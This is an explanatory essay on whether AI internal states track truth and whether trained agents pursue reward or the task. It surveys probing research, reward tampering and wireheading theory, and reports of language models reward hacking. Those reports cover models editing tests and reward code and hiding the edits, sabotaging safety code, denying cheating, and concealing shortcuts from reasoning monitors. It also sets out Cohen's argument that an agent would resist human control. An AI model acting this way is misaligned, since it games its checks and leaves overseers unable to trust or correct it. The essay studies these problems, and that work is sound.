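With language models, the question is usually whether a state follows the truth of a statement or something that normally goes with it, such as the answer the model is about to give. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models, each on one of 12 tasks. They used the Alice-and-Bob design that Johnston and colleagues later borrowed. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he would say that 23 + 45 = 78 is true.

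The experimenters trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the right answer and the model's answer are the same, and then applied them to Bob's. On questions where Alice and Bob disagree, a probe that tracks the truth should give Alice's answer, and one that tracks the model's output should give Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually gave Alice's answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 in a gap that ran from 0.53 to 0.87.

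In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth, although those layers still contained information about the truth. A probe trained with the correct answers on Bob's prompts could recover the truth from the final layer almost as well as on Alice's (0.862 against 0.867). But an overseer who had the correct answers for Bob's prompts would not need the probe.

Probes trained instead on Bob's answers to Bob's prompts also failed to follow the model's output when the name changed to Alice. This suggests that the activations carry information about Bob's rule even when the model isn't using it to answer. If so, a state can persist when the name changes without tracking truth. Alice was also always right, so the results are equally consistent with a state that tracks what Alice would say and one that tracks what is true.

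### Searching for knowledge without labels

Probes of this kind need correct answers to learn from, which nobody has for the hardest questions. Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search that does without them. It gives the model each question twice, once with "yes" added and once with "no", and looks for a probe whose two outputs behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. If the outputs are p and q, the loss for that question is

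```
loss = [p − (1 − q)]² + min(p, q)²
```

The first term is zero when p and q add up to one. The second pushes the smaller of them towards zero, so that the probe can't output 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a model besides its knowledge would meet these conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can bring both terms to zero by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could output p = 1 and q = 0 for questions that end with the word *banana*, and p = 0 and q = 1 for the rest. Both terms would be zero for every question, although the probe has nothing to do with truth.

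The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Many of the probes identified the added word perfectly, and overall accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

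The probe may have detected something simpler than Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that each prompt contained two verdicts, one from Alice and one added at the end. A feature that registered only whether the two words matched would give the same results. Alice's opinion is the more distal candidate for what the feature represents, and the match between the words is the more proximal one. Their experiment did not distinguish between the two.

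Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have similar problems. Tracking what different groups and famous people believe is useful to a model trained on the internet, and a person's beliefs are about as consistent as knowledge is.

### Standards for belief

If neither accuracy nor consistency identifies belief, several requirements together might do better. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

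| Standard | What it requires | A way to fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer | It is right no more often than a guess |
| Coherence | It respects logic and gives the same result when we rephrase a statement | It marks "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as both true |
| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects | It works for cities but not for numbers |
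| Use | The model relies on it, as an agent relies on beliefs, in deciding what to output | Altering it leaves the answers as they were |

They give an example of failure from their own earlier work. A set of probes had identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy, but none of the statements contained "not". When the test included negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, even though some of the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

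Testing whether a model uses a state is harder here than in Othello, where the researchers knew how altering the board should change the next move. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest asking a model what to take out in the rain, then pushing its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If it now recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the state as a belief. But a model trying to deceive the user would also rely on what it actually believes, and would give different answers. The experimenter therefore needs some idea of the model's goals before she can predict how a change of belief should affect its answers.

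The standards rule out many rival accounts of what a state represents, but not all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "believed by most Westerners" coincides with truth on most usable test sets and is roughly coherent. It could also be uniform, and a model trained to please Western readers might well use it. An experimenter can distinguish it from truth by testing popular mistakes, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but only if she has thought of the rival and knows the truth in those cases.

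### Probes fitted where truth and answer agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe can mislead badly when its training cases never separate two things it could be detecting. A prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and a speaker then asks the model for it. The model should answer truthfully if the speaker is an ally and give the opposite value if the speaker is a rival.

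The true value and the expected answer always match on ally prompts, so a probe trained on those prompts could be tracking either. They are always opposite on rival prompts, so if the probe scores an AUROC of 0.1 for truth there, it scores 0.9 for the expected answer. The table gives the AUROC for truth on rival prompts, using the final layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
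|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded, but gives every rival the same answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that a linear probe could still read the truth from the first three models, although an engineer who saw only the third column might conclude that they had learned to hide it or had stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including correct labels for rival prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two candidates.

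Even the training labels and a perfect score on allies don't determine how a probe will perform on other cases. Jayabahu kept one Llama model unchanged and varied the wording of its instructions. Under one wording, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe trained under a standard wording scored 0.986 on the same prompts, although both had been right about every ally.

The experiment separates the flag's true value from the model's answer, but not from the words that state it, because the prompt gave the value outright. The successful probe may therefore have been detecting a stored copy of that sentence. Jayabahu also tried versions in which the model had to infer the value, but no model deceived rivals reliably in them. He didn't test whether the models use the information the probe detected.

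### Facts that stay the same while the conversation changes

Other recent experiments keep the facts fixed and change what someone says about them. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers, froze it, and tracked its readings after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the readings moved with whichever answer the model kept. *Social Priors* (2026) ran a similar test on copies of a larger model, each fine-tuned on a different description of the world, using a truth direction taken from the original model. Negating the claims in a copy's own description lowered the readings, while negating those in descriptions it had learned to reject raised them. This held in all 12 cases that could be tested, so the direction was not simply responding to familiar wording.

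In both experiments, the facts stayed the same and the state followed something about the model. The state could still be about the facts. When a person gives in to a confident friend, her new belief is about the facts even though they haven't changed. But in *Not One Belief*, a state that only registered which answer the model was going to give would behave the same way. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would need a model that keeps its belief while changing its answer, as Mallen and colleagues' models seem to do for Bob.

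*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) rules out another explanation, that the truth probe only picks up what a character from a given era would accept. The researchers trained a second probe to separate claims that people of that era believed from claims they did not, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's. They warn that the truth probe may still be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is.

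Likelihood is fairly easy to vary independently of truth, because some false sentences are common and some true ones are rare. It is much harder to separate truth from what reliable sources say. An experimenter who labels statements as true or false usually takes the labels from those sources, so a state that followed the sources, mistakes included, would match the labels perfectly. She could detect this only with cases where the sources are wrong and she has learned the truth another way, for instance by opening the vault.

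## When the reward signal stands in for the object

A network that tracks the real diamond may still pursue something else. In reinforcement learning, the reward is an obvious candidate, because the diamond and the reward normally occurred together during training.

Researchers call the extreme case wireheading. The word goes back to experiments in 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats could press a button to stimulate themselves, and soon did so without stopping to eat or sleep.

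### Two ways to raise the reward without the diamond

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write reward as

```
reward = R(S; θ)
```

where S is the state of the world and θ is the reward function in use, such as the monitor's program. (R is the usual letter for reward, and in this section it no longer stands for a pattern of activations.) An agent that maximises the number it receives can do so by changing S, for example by locking a door, which is what the owner wants. It can also change θ by replacing the monitor's program with one that always pays the maximum. This is reward-function tampering, and it includes misleading the people who update the program.

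No monitor has access to the whole state of the world. It receives an observation O, which also depends on the set-up of the camera, φ:

```
O = O(S; φ)
reward = R(O; θ)
```

A photograph taped over the lens changes φ but not the monitor's program, so it counts as input tampering. Gwern describes a small example that Stuart Armstrong devised in 2015, in which an agent on a 5 by 7 grid is supposed to push a single block into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a block go in. The agent can increase its chance of a reward by moving a block in front of the camera and then pushing several into the hole.

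Input tampering is hard to define in purely physical terms, because the camera still records whatever is in front of it after someone tapes up the photograph. Everitt and colleagues therefore define φ as the relation between the observation and the features of the world that matter for the task, and count a change as tampering if it takes this relation outside its intended range. Hiding the empty plinth behind a picture is tampering by this definition, but turning the camera a little is not. So we have to specify that the task concerns the diamond before we can say what counts as tampering with the vault's camera.

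An agent can also earn unintended reward without tampering. If the monitor's program rewards any glittering stone, the agent can earn reward by putting a glass copy on the plinth, even though the camera and the program both work as designed. Everitt and colleagues leave this kind of "gaming" aside, and their solutions do not prevent it.

### A causal influence diagram of the vault

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of a situation an agent could use to get what it pursues. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. In the vault, three paths lead from the agent's action to its reward:

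```
action → diamond            → image → reward
action → camera set-up φ    → image → reward
action → reward function θ          → reward
```

The owner wants the agent to use only the path through the diamond. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would increase its reward. It can have such a goal for φ or θ only if they lie on a path from its action to its reward, as both do here. Without that path, the agent can't have the goal, however clever it becomes.

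The diagram cannot prove that the goal exists. The arrows would be the same if the monitor already gave the maximum reward in every situation, but the agent would then gain nothing by rewriting the program. Tampering may also reduce the agent's later rewards. If the agent sees through the monitor's camera, it blinds itself by covering the lens, and it may need to see to earn those rewards. An agent with its own camera would not have this problem.

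### The delusion box

The most general kind of input tampering gives an agent complete control over what it observes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that the agent can program to alter its observations in any way. All of the agent's observations pass through this box. Their agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and would need unlimited computing power.

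The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show it the maximum reward, whatever happens outside. From then on, only damage to its own code could reduce its reward. Ring and Orseau conclude that under reasonable circumstances it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. Of the agents they compared, only the knowledge-seeking one behaved completely as expected, because an agent can't learn anything from a box that shows what the agent programmed it to show.

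*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, represents the problem as one tile on a grid. An agent that steps on the tile replaces its reward with the largest number the software can safely handle, about 10<sup>16</sup>, far more than it could get by following the rules.

These results follow almost directly from the agent's definition. Its goal concerns only its inputs, so an altered input fulfils the goal as well as a genuine one. The results don't show whether an agent would acquire such a goal if its designers wanted the reward to be about something in the world.

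### Finding out what the reward depends on

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in the provision of its reward. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses then fit all the agent's experience. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera reads. Cohen says in a Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, that he took these names from the problem of distal content.

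Both hypotheses gave every past reward the same probability, so past data cannot change the odds between them:

```
P(proximal | past)     P(proximal)
------------------  =  -----------
 P(distal | past)       P(distal)
```

The agent could test the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. As Cohen and Hutter explain in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, its reward would then match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal hypothesis that the reward tracks the number on the box. No observation could refute the proximal hypothesis that the reward tracks what the camera sees, because every reward the agent receives has come through the camera. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about people who send a reward to show that they are satisfied. The agent may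 conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

Whether the test is worth making depends on how long the agent has left. Suppose the vault agent expects to earn 0.6 a day by guarding the diamond. It could spend a day checking whether a photograph pays as well. If reward depends on the image, the photograph earns 1 that day and every day afterwards. If reward depends on the diamond, the agent earns nothing on the day of the test and then goes back to guarding. With T days left and a probability p that reward depends on the image, it can expect

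```
from guarding:   0.6 × T
from testing:    p × T + (1 − p) × 0.6 × (T − 1)
```

Testing is better if p is above 0.6 / (0.4T + 0.6). With five days left, the agent should test only if p is above about 23%, but with 1,000 days left, a p above about 0.15% is enough. An agent that plans far ahead would therefore run the experiment even if it thought the proximal hypothesis very unlikely.

Once the agent has learned that its reward depends on what the camera records, its best plan is to control that for as long as possible. People would try to stop it, so it would also benefit from preventing them. Cohen thinks the agent would always have reason to do more, because more energy and better defences could always make its reward slightly more secure, for example by turning a 99.9999% chance of keeping it into a 99.99999% chance. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would be competing with the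 agent for all the usable energy on Earth.

The argument rests on six assumptions, and in the interview Cohen describes ways in which most of them could fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks that need no new reasoning about the goal |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent designed to expect the worst |
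| It does not start with a strong bias towards the distal hypothesis | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a hypothesis about computers on Earth |
| Experiments cost it little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some plan open to it would secure control of its reward | An agent that can only show text to an operator sealed in a room with it, and whose rewards end when the operator leaves |
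| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | Cohen offers no case and finds this one fairly clear |

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that violates the second assumption. The agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts. In the vault, the worst case for testing is that reward depends on the diamond, which makes the test worth 0.6(T − 1). Guarding is worth 0.6T on either hypothesis, so the agent guards the diamond and never finds out what its reward depends on.

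The assumption about bias is the most open to question. Designers might add a button that cancels a reward whenever someone has interfered with the camera. The proximal hypothesis survives this only by becoming more complicated: "reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button". Cohen allows that enough changes of this kind might make an agent ignore the proximal hypothesis, and would like people to find out. Schulte preferred the more natural candidate when saying what a toad's state is about. Here the agent itself would need a similar preference, and adding a condition to a theory would not give it one.

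### Turner's reply

Cohen's agent chooses actions by predicting reward. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a network *with* reward need not produce a network that does this. He has in mind a family of methods known as policy gradients. In the simplest of them, each update to the network's connection strengths is proportional to

```
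reward × ∇ log π(a | s)
```

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Reward only multiplies this change, so the network need not receive reward as an input or have any state that represents it. If the network locked a door because a stranger was coming, and a reward followed, the update makes it more likely to lock doors when strangers come.

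Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward when it must choose between reward and completing the task. The vault agent would qualify if it gave up the diamond whenever a photograph would bring more reward. He grants that AIXI is such an agent but doubts that we can learn much from it about networks trained in practice.

One argument against Turner is that training keeps whatever gets the most reward, so it should eventually produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, and most people do not pursue fitness. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward.

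Some learning methods provably end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but the proofs typically require the agent to keep trying every action. A real agent won't do that, and if it never takes over the monitor, no update makes it more likely to do so. By the time it understands what the monitor does, it may already have the goal of guarding the diamond. It could then foresee that taking over the monitor would train it to care about the monitor, and leave the monitor alone so that it keeps its goal of guarding the diamond.

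This reply shows that being trained on reward doesn't imply pursuing reward, but it doesn't show that the agent pursues the diamond. If the diamond, its image and the reward always occurred together in training, then training selected equally strongly for pursuing each of them, and the argument about red objects also applies to the diamond.

### Counter-replies

Cohen responds in the interview with the example of an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't know beforehand what counts as success in each game, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. That observation arrives through a physical channel that the agent could interfere with. Cohen also doubts that a system could be far better than any person at obtaining reward without in some sense trying to obtain it.

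Cohen regards part of the disagreement as verbal. If someone says that a chess program only wants to win, he would say it is convinced that reward comes from winning. He thinks his wording is more useful because it shows how strong a bias the program needs to never consider anything else. That seems fair, but experiments would have to establish whether trained networks have such biases, and Turner's argument gives a reason to expect that some do.

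Cohen answers that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens. Sperm banks have not existed long enough to affect what people want. A training program with a model of the world could test an agent on imagined cases like this before they arise, and remove goals that only happened to coincide with reward in the past.

Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. In *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he withdraws his argument that an agent early in training cannot yet have thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, including claims that clever AI systems try to maximise it, and they might behave accordingly. To prove his prediction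 wrong, a trained system would have to choose getting reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and do so by trying to influence the reward signal itself. As evidence for his view, he notes that language models have very rarely rewritten their reward function when given the chance.

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to study when training would favour reasoning about reward. In each attempt at a task, the system either reasons about what the grader will reward or relies on a skill specific to that task. Reasoning about the grader is useful in many tasks, so learning it in one can help in others. With enough different tasks, this reasoning can become dominant even if it was very rare at first. The model assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. It also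 assumes that improving at one approach doesn't help with the other, which its author admits is probably unrealistic.

In reply to a reader, the author says that the model doesn't specify what such a system would understand by "reward". It could be what the grader wants, whatever changes the system's weights, or the number in a particular memory location. So reward also has near and far links. A system that pursued what the grader wants might serve the owner quite well, while one that pursued the number in memory would not need her or the diamond.

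The links can be hard to tell apart in practice. A reader of Turner's later post mentions an AI system that was told to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer to show zero. Another reader thinks the timer was an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than part of the function, but admits there are borderline cases. Everitt and colleagues similarly concede that whether an agent has tampered with θ depends on which part of the world we choose to call the reward function.

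### Designs that put the goal on the object

Turner's reply gives little reassurance about a system that does search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, as the planner in the ELK vault did. Designers have proposed changing the criterion for judging such a system's plans.

| Design | Path it removes | What it needs in order to be about the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Judge plans by the present reward function | From the action through θ to the reward | A reward function that already recognises diamonds |
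| Compute utility from a learned model of the world | From the action through φ to the utility | Someone, or some rule, to pick out the diamond in the model |
| Base reward on the agent's beliefs | From the action through φ to the reward | Beliefs that track the diamond, and a reward function that can read them |
| Decoupled approval | From an action to the verdict on that same action | A person who can tell which actions keep the diamond safe |

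An ordinary agent planning at time k adds up the rewards that it will actually receive. An agent of the first kind in the table adds up what its present reward function would pay for the same future:

```
ordinary agent:             Σ R(S_t; θ_t)
present reward function:    Σ R(S_t; θ_k)
```

An agent that judges possible futures by its monitor's current program sees no benefit in replacing that program with one that always gives the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves.

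Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first, but the user corrects it if the agent walks past. An ordinary agent does best by changing the settings so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collecting everything. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function leaves the settings alone, but if it foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. They prevent this by having the agent plan as though its present function would govern all its later choices. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

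This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward depends on the state of the world. If other people could read the function, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The design also doesn't protect the camera. If θ rewards images of diamonds, the agent has no reason to rewrite θ, but it still has a reason to tape a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera.

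*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a closely related design by Daniel Dewey. A capable reward maximiser will work against each measure its designers take to stop it from seizing its reward. Dewey's agent instead uses its own utility function to evaluate the future it expects, which removes the problem. But Demski and Garrabrant add that the problem could return if the agent recognises objects only fairly well. This is a serious difficulty for a planner, because a search through many millions of plans can find an object that the recogniser mistakes for a diamond, even if it makes that mistake with only one object in a million.

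Bill Hibbard's 2012 paper *Model-based utility functions* proposes an agent that first learns a model of its surroundings from what it observes, and then computes utility from the model. In the vault, the agent would use the camera's image as evidence about the diamond, and its utility would no longer depend directly on the image. Taping up a photograph would add no utility, because the agent's model would include the photograph, the tape and the empty plinth.

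The model is learned, so nobody knows in advance which part of it will represent the diamond. Hibbard proposes writing a specification that the agent matches to structures in its model after learning them. His *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the model must be accurate, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. That is true, but accuracy isn't enough, because a model can predict the vault perfectly in terms of atoms and still leave the agent with the wrong match for "diamond".

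Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea into rewards based on beliefs. The reward function takes the agent's belief state as input. The agent uses this summary of its past observations and actions to predict what it will see next. In one of their examples, an agent can stick little pictures of diamonds on its own lens. It saw the real diamonds before it did so and could see them again if it removed the pictures, so keeping track of where they are helps it predict what it would see. If no possible observation would reveal the diamond, training a model only to predict observations does not encourage it to track the diamond. The same largely applies to the predictor in the ELK vault after the robber permanently rigs the camera.

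The reward function also has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. One version of the model might represent 90% confidence that the diamond is present as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the earlier version would give high reward when the later version believed the vault was empty. Everitt and colleagues show how to build the agent so that it has no incentive to change its predictive model, which keeps the relation between the world and its beliefs stable. They then assume a reward function that interprets the beliefs correctly, but such a function would be very close to the direct translator that Christiano and colleagues were looking for.

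Another option is to treat reward as evidence about what the owner wants. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose an agent that uses its reward signal to learn a utility function, with a constraint on its actions that removes the incentive to wirehead. Corrupted evidence is of little use to agents that learn what people want in this general way. But such an agent never observes whether it has understood the owner correctly, so the designers have to specify how her feedback relates to her wishes. Everitt and colleagues point out that, within its model, the agent cannot learn this relation from data. The designers therefore decide, correctly or not, whether the message or the thing it refers to is what matters, which Cohen's agent had to guess.

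### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, proposes a different approach, in which the agent needs no internal representation of the diamond. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks a person whether she approves of the other. She judges that second action by its long-term merits, and training makes the action more or less likely according to her verdict.

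Suppose the vault agent guards the diamond 90% of the time and tampers with the feedback 10%. The person gives guarding 1 point and tampering 0, but each time the agent tampers, it adds 10 points to the recorded score.

| | Average verdict on guarding | Average verdict on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| She judges the action that the agent carried out | 1 | 10 |
| She judges an action drawn separately | 2 | 1 |

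With ordinary feedback, tampering earns the higher score and training reinforces it. With decoupled feedback, the 10 extra points arrive one time in ten whichever action she is judging, so both averages go up by 1 and guarding stays ahead. In the formula for policy gradients, the extra points drop out of the average update because the action carried out is independent of the action b that she judges:

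```
average of [extra × ∇ log π(b | s)]
   = average extra × average of ∇ log π(b | s)
   = average extra × 0
```

The last average is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to one, so no change to the network can raise them all.

The guarantee depends on the kind of tampering. If the agent's interference added 20 points only to verdicts about tampering, those verdicts would average 2 while the average for guarding stayed at 1, and training would favour tampering. Uesato and colleagues prove their result for a natural class of corruptions that excludes cases like this. They also found that the method worked in simulated three-dimensional worlds where agents could tamper with their feedback.

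The person also has to know which actions keep the diamond safe. Decoupling protects the channel through which she answers, but it doesn't correct her verdict if she sincerely approves of a plan without realising that it will leave a fake on the plinth.

### Pointing a system at things in the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky claims in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that nobody knows how to use loss functions, sensory inputs and rewards to deliberately point a system's goals at particular things in its environment, rather than at fairly shallow functions of its sense data and reward. He grants that such goals can arise, since people's goals are at least partly about the world around them.

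The designs above do not refute him. Each one that removes the path through the camera needs a component that finds the diamond in a learned model. If engineers train that component on labelled examples, its score depends on the labels, which depend on what someone saw. The component might still track the diamond rather than images or opinions. Networks trained on lists of Othello moves came to track something close to the board, but nobody chose in advance what their states would track.

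In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, describes what the missing component would have to do. People care about things in their own models of the world, including many they never observe directly. A mother whose son is abroad wants him to be happy, and would not be satisfied by a drug that made her believe he was. To serve her, a system must find whatever in its own model corresponds to "my son is happy" in hers. There may be no exact match, because the two models can divide up the world differently and hers may contain things that do not exist.

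The same gap between models made the direct translator hard to define, but a mistake is likely to do more harm here. A reporter that misidentifies the diamond gives the owner some wrong answers, whereas a planner using the same faulty match will search for situations where the fault makes a plan seem better than it is.

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) tries to do without an explicit match. In his example, a robot has already learned a good deal about the world, including what diamonds are, and a person presses a button to reward it when it goes to a diamond. Each reward should strengthen the computations that led the robot there, and Turner expects many of these to use its existing concept of a diamond. As the robot becomes more capable, it should understand that if it pressed the button, its goals would change and fewer diamonds would result, so it should avoid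 pressing it. Turner would count the approach as a success if the robot made a great many diamonds while also pursuing other things.

This agrees with what we know about people, who learned to care about their friends without anyone defining friendship. It also assumes that the robot's concept is about diamonds and not their appearance, which correlation could not settle for the vault network. Turner reports that Wentworth objected to the story because it gave no reason why the robot wouldn't find unintended ways to earn the reward. If the person sometimes presses the button for a piece of glass, each of those presses strengthens the robot's tendency to go to whatever *looks* like a diamond to her.

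Turner could reply that the order matters, because a robot that already seeks real diamonds may not be much affected by a few mistaken rewards later. An experimenter could test this with two simulated robots that can tell glass from diamond when the person can't. One would encounter glass from the start, and the other only after it had learned to fetch real diamonds. If the order matters, the second robot should choose the diamond more often when both are in the room.

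## What language models do when the test and the task come apart

Programming tasks give language models many chances to earn reward without doing the work. A user describes the program she wants, and tests run the finished code and check its outputs. In training, the reward usually depends on those tests. The working program corresponds to the diamond, and the passing tests to the camera image. If she asks for a function that sorts lists and the tests try only three lists, a model can pass by storing the three answers. It can also edit the test file, which is more like taping a photograph over the lens. Researchers call both reward hacking.

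### From flattery to the reward code

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested whether a model that learns mild reward hacking goes on to worse kinds. The researchers trained a model on a series of exploitable tasks. In an early one it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked done. They then gave it access, for the first time, to the code that computed its reward. It edited that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model that had not been trained on the series never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. The rate was only about 0.14%, and the tasks were built to be exploited, but the model went from flattery to reward tampering without any training on tampering.

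A year later, hacking was visible without specially built tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes models from several developers that reached impossibly high scores on METR's tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task set-up. The models also showed awareness that users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked about it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 METR had found its highest cheating rate yet for a public model in one of its standard set-ups. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests.

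In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing some ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that the AI company Anthropic had used in real training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, when asked to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Most of this other misbehavior disappeared when the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, though the model still cheated. Cheating earned the same reward under both prompts, so what the model learned from it depended partly on how the prompt described it.

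*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing programming problems so that they contradict the task description and no honest solution can pass. It counts every pass as cheating, and leading models passed often. But a programmer who finds a test that requires 7 where the description implies 6 may reasonably suspect that the description is wrong, so a pass is good evidence of cheating only if the model was told which one takes priority.

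Clearer instructions don't always reduce reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares hacking rates under several prompts. The rate was 80% under the original prompt and 95% under one that asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The rise could be due to chance, but a model that had merely misunderstood what the designer wanted should have hacked less under the second prompt.

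### A penalty on the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning over the run, while features of its solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

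If those features are a fair count of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. Anyone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though shortcuts increased.

The penalty applied to a sign of the behaviour, much as a vault owner might fine an agent whenever its log mentioned a photograph. The agent could avoid the fine by leaving the vault's camera alone or by leaving the photograph out of the log. Google's run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer visible, the amount of hacking talk stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence about hacking.

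By the end of the run, the model may still weigh each shortcut in its activations without writing this down, or it may take shortcuts without weighing them at all. A researcher could train a probe on the shortcuts the model discussed openly early in the run and apply it to the ones it took without comment at the end. She would have to check that the probe wasn't just detecting the words, because such a probe would find nothing in the later cases whether or not the model had weighed the shortcut.

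### Three explanations

A model that edits a test file may be pursuing the score, that is, working out what the grader will reward and acting accordingly. The grader is whatever assigns the score, such as a test program, another model or a person.

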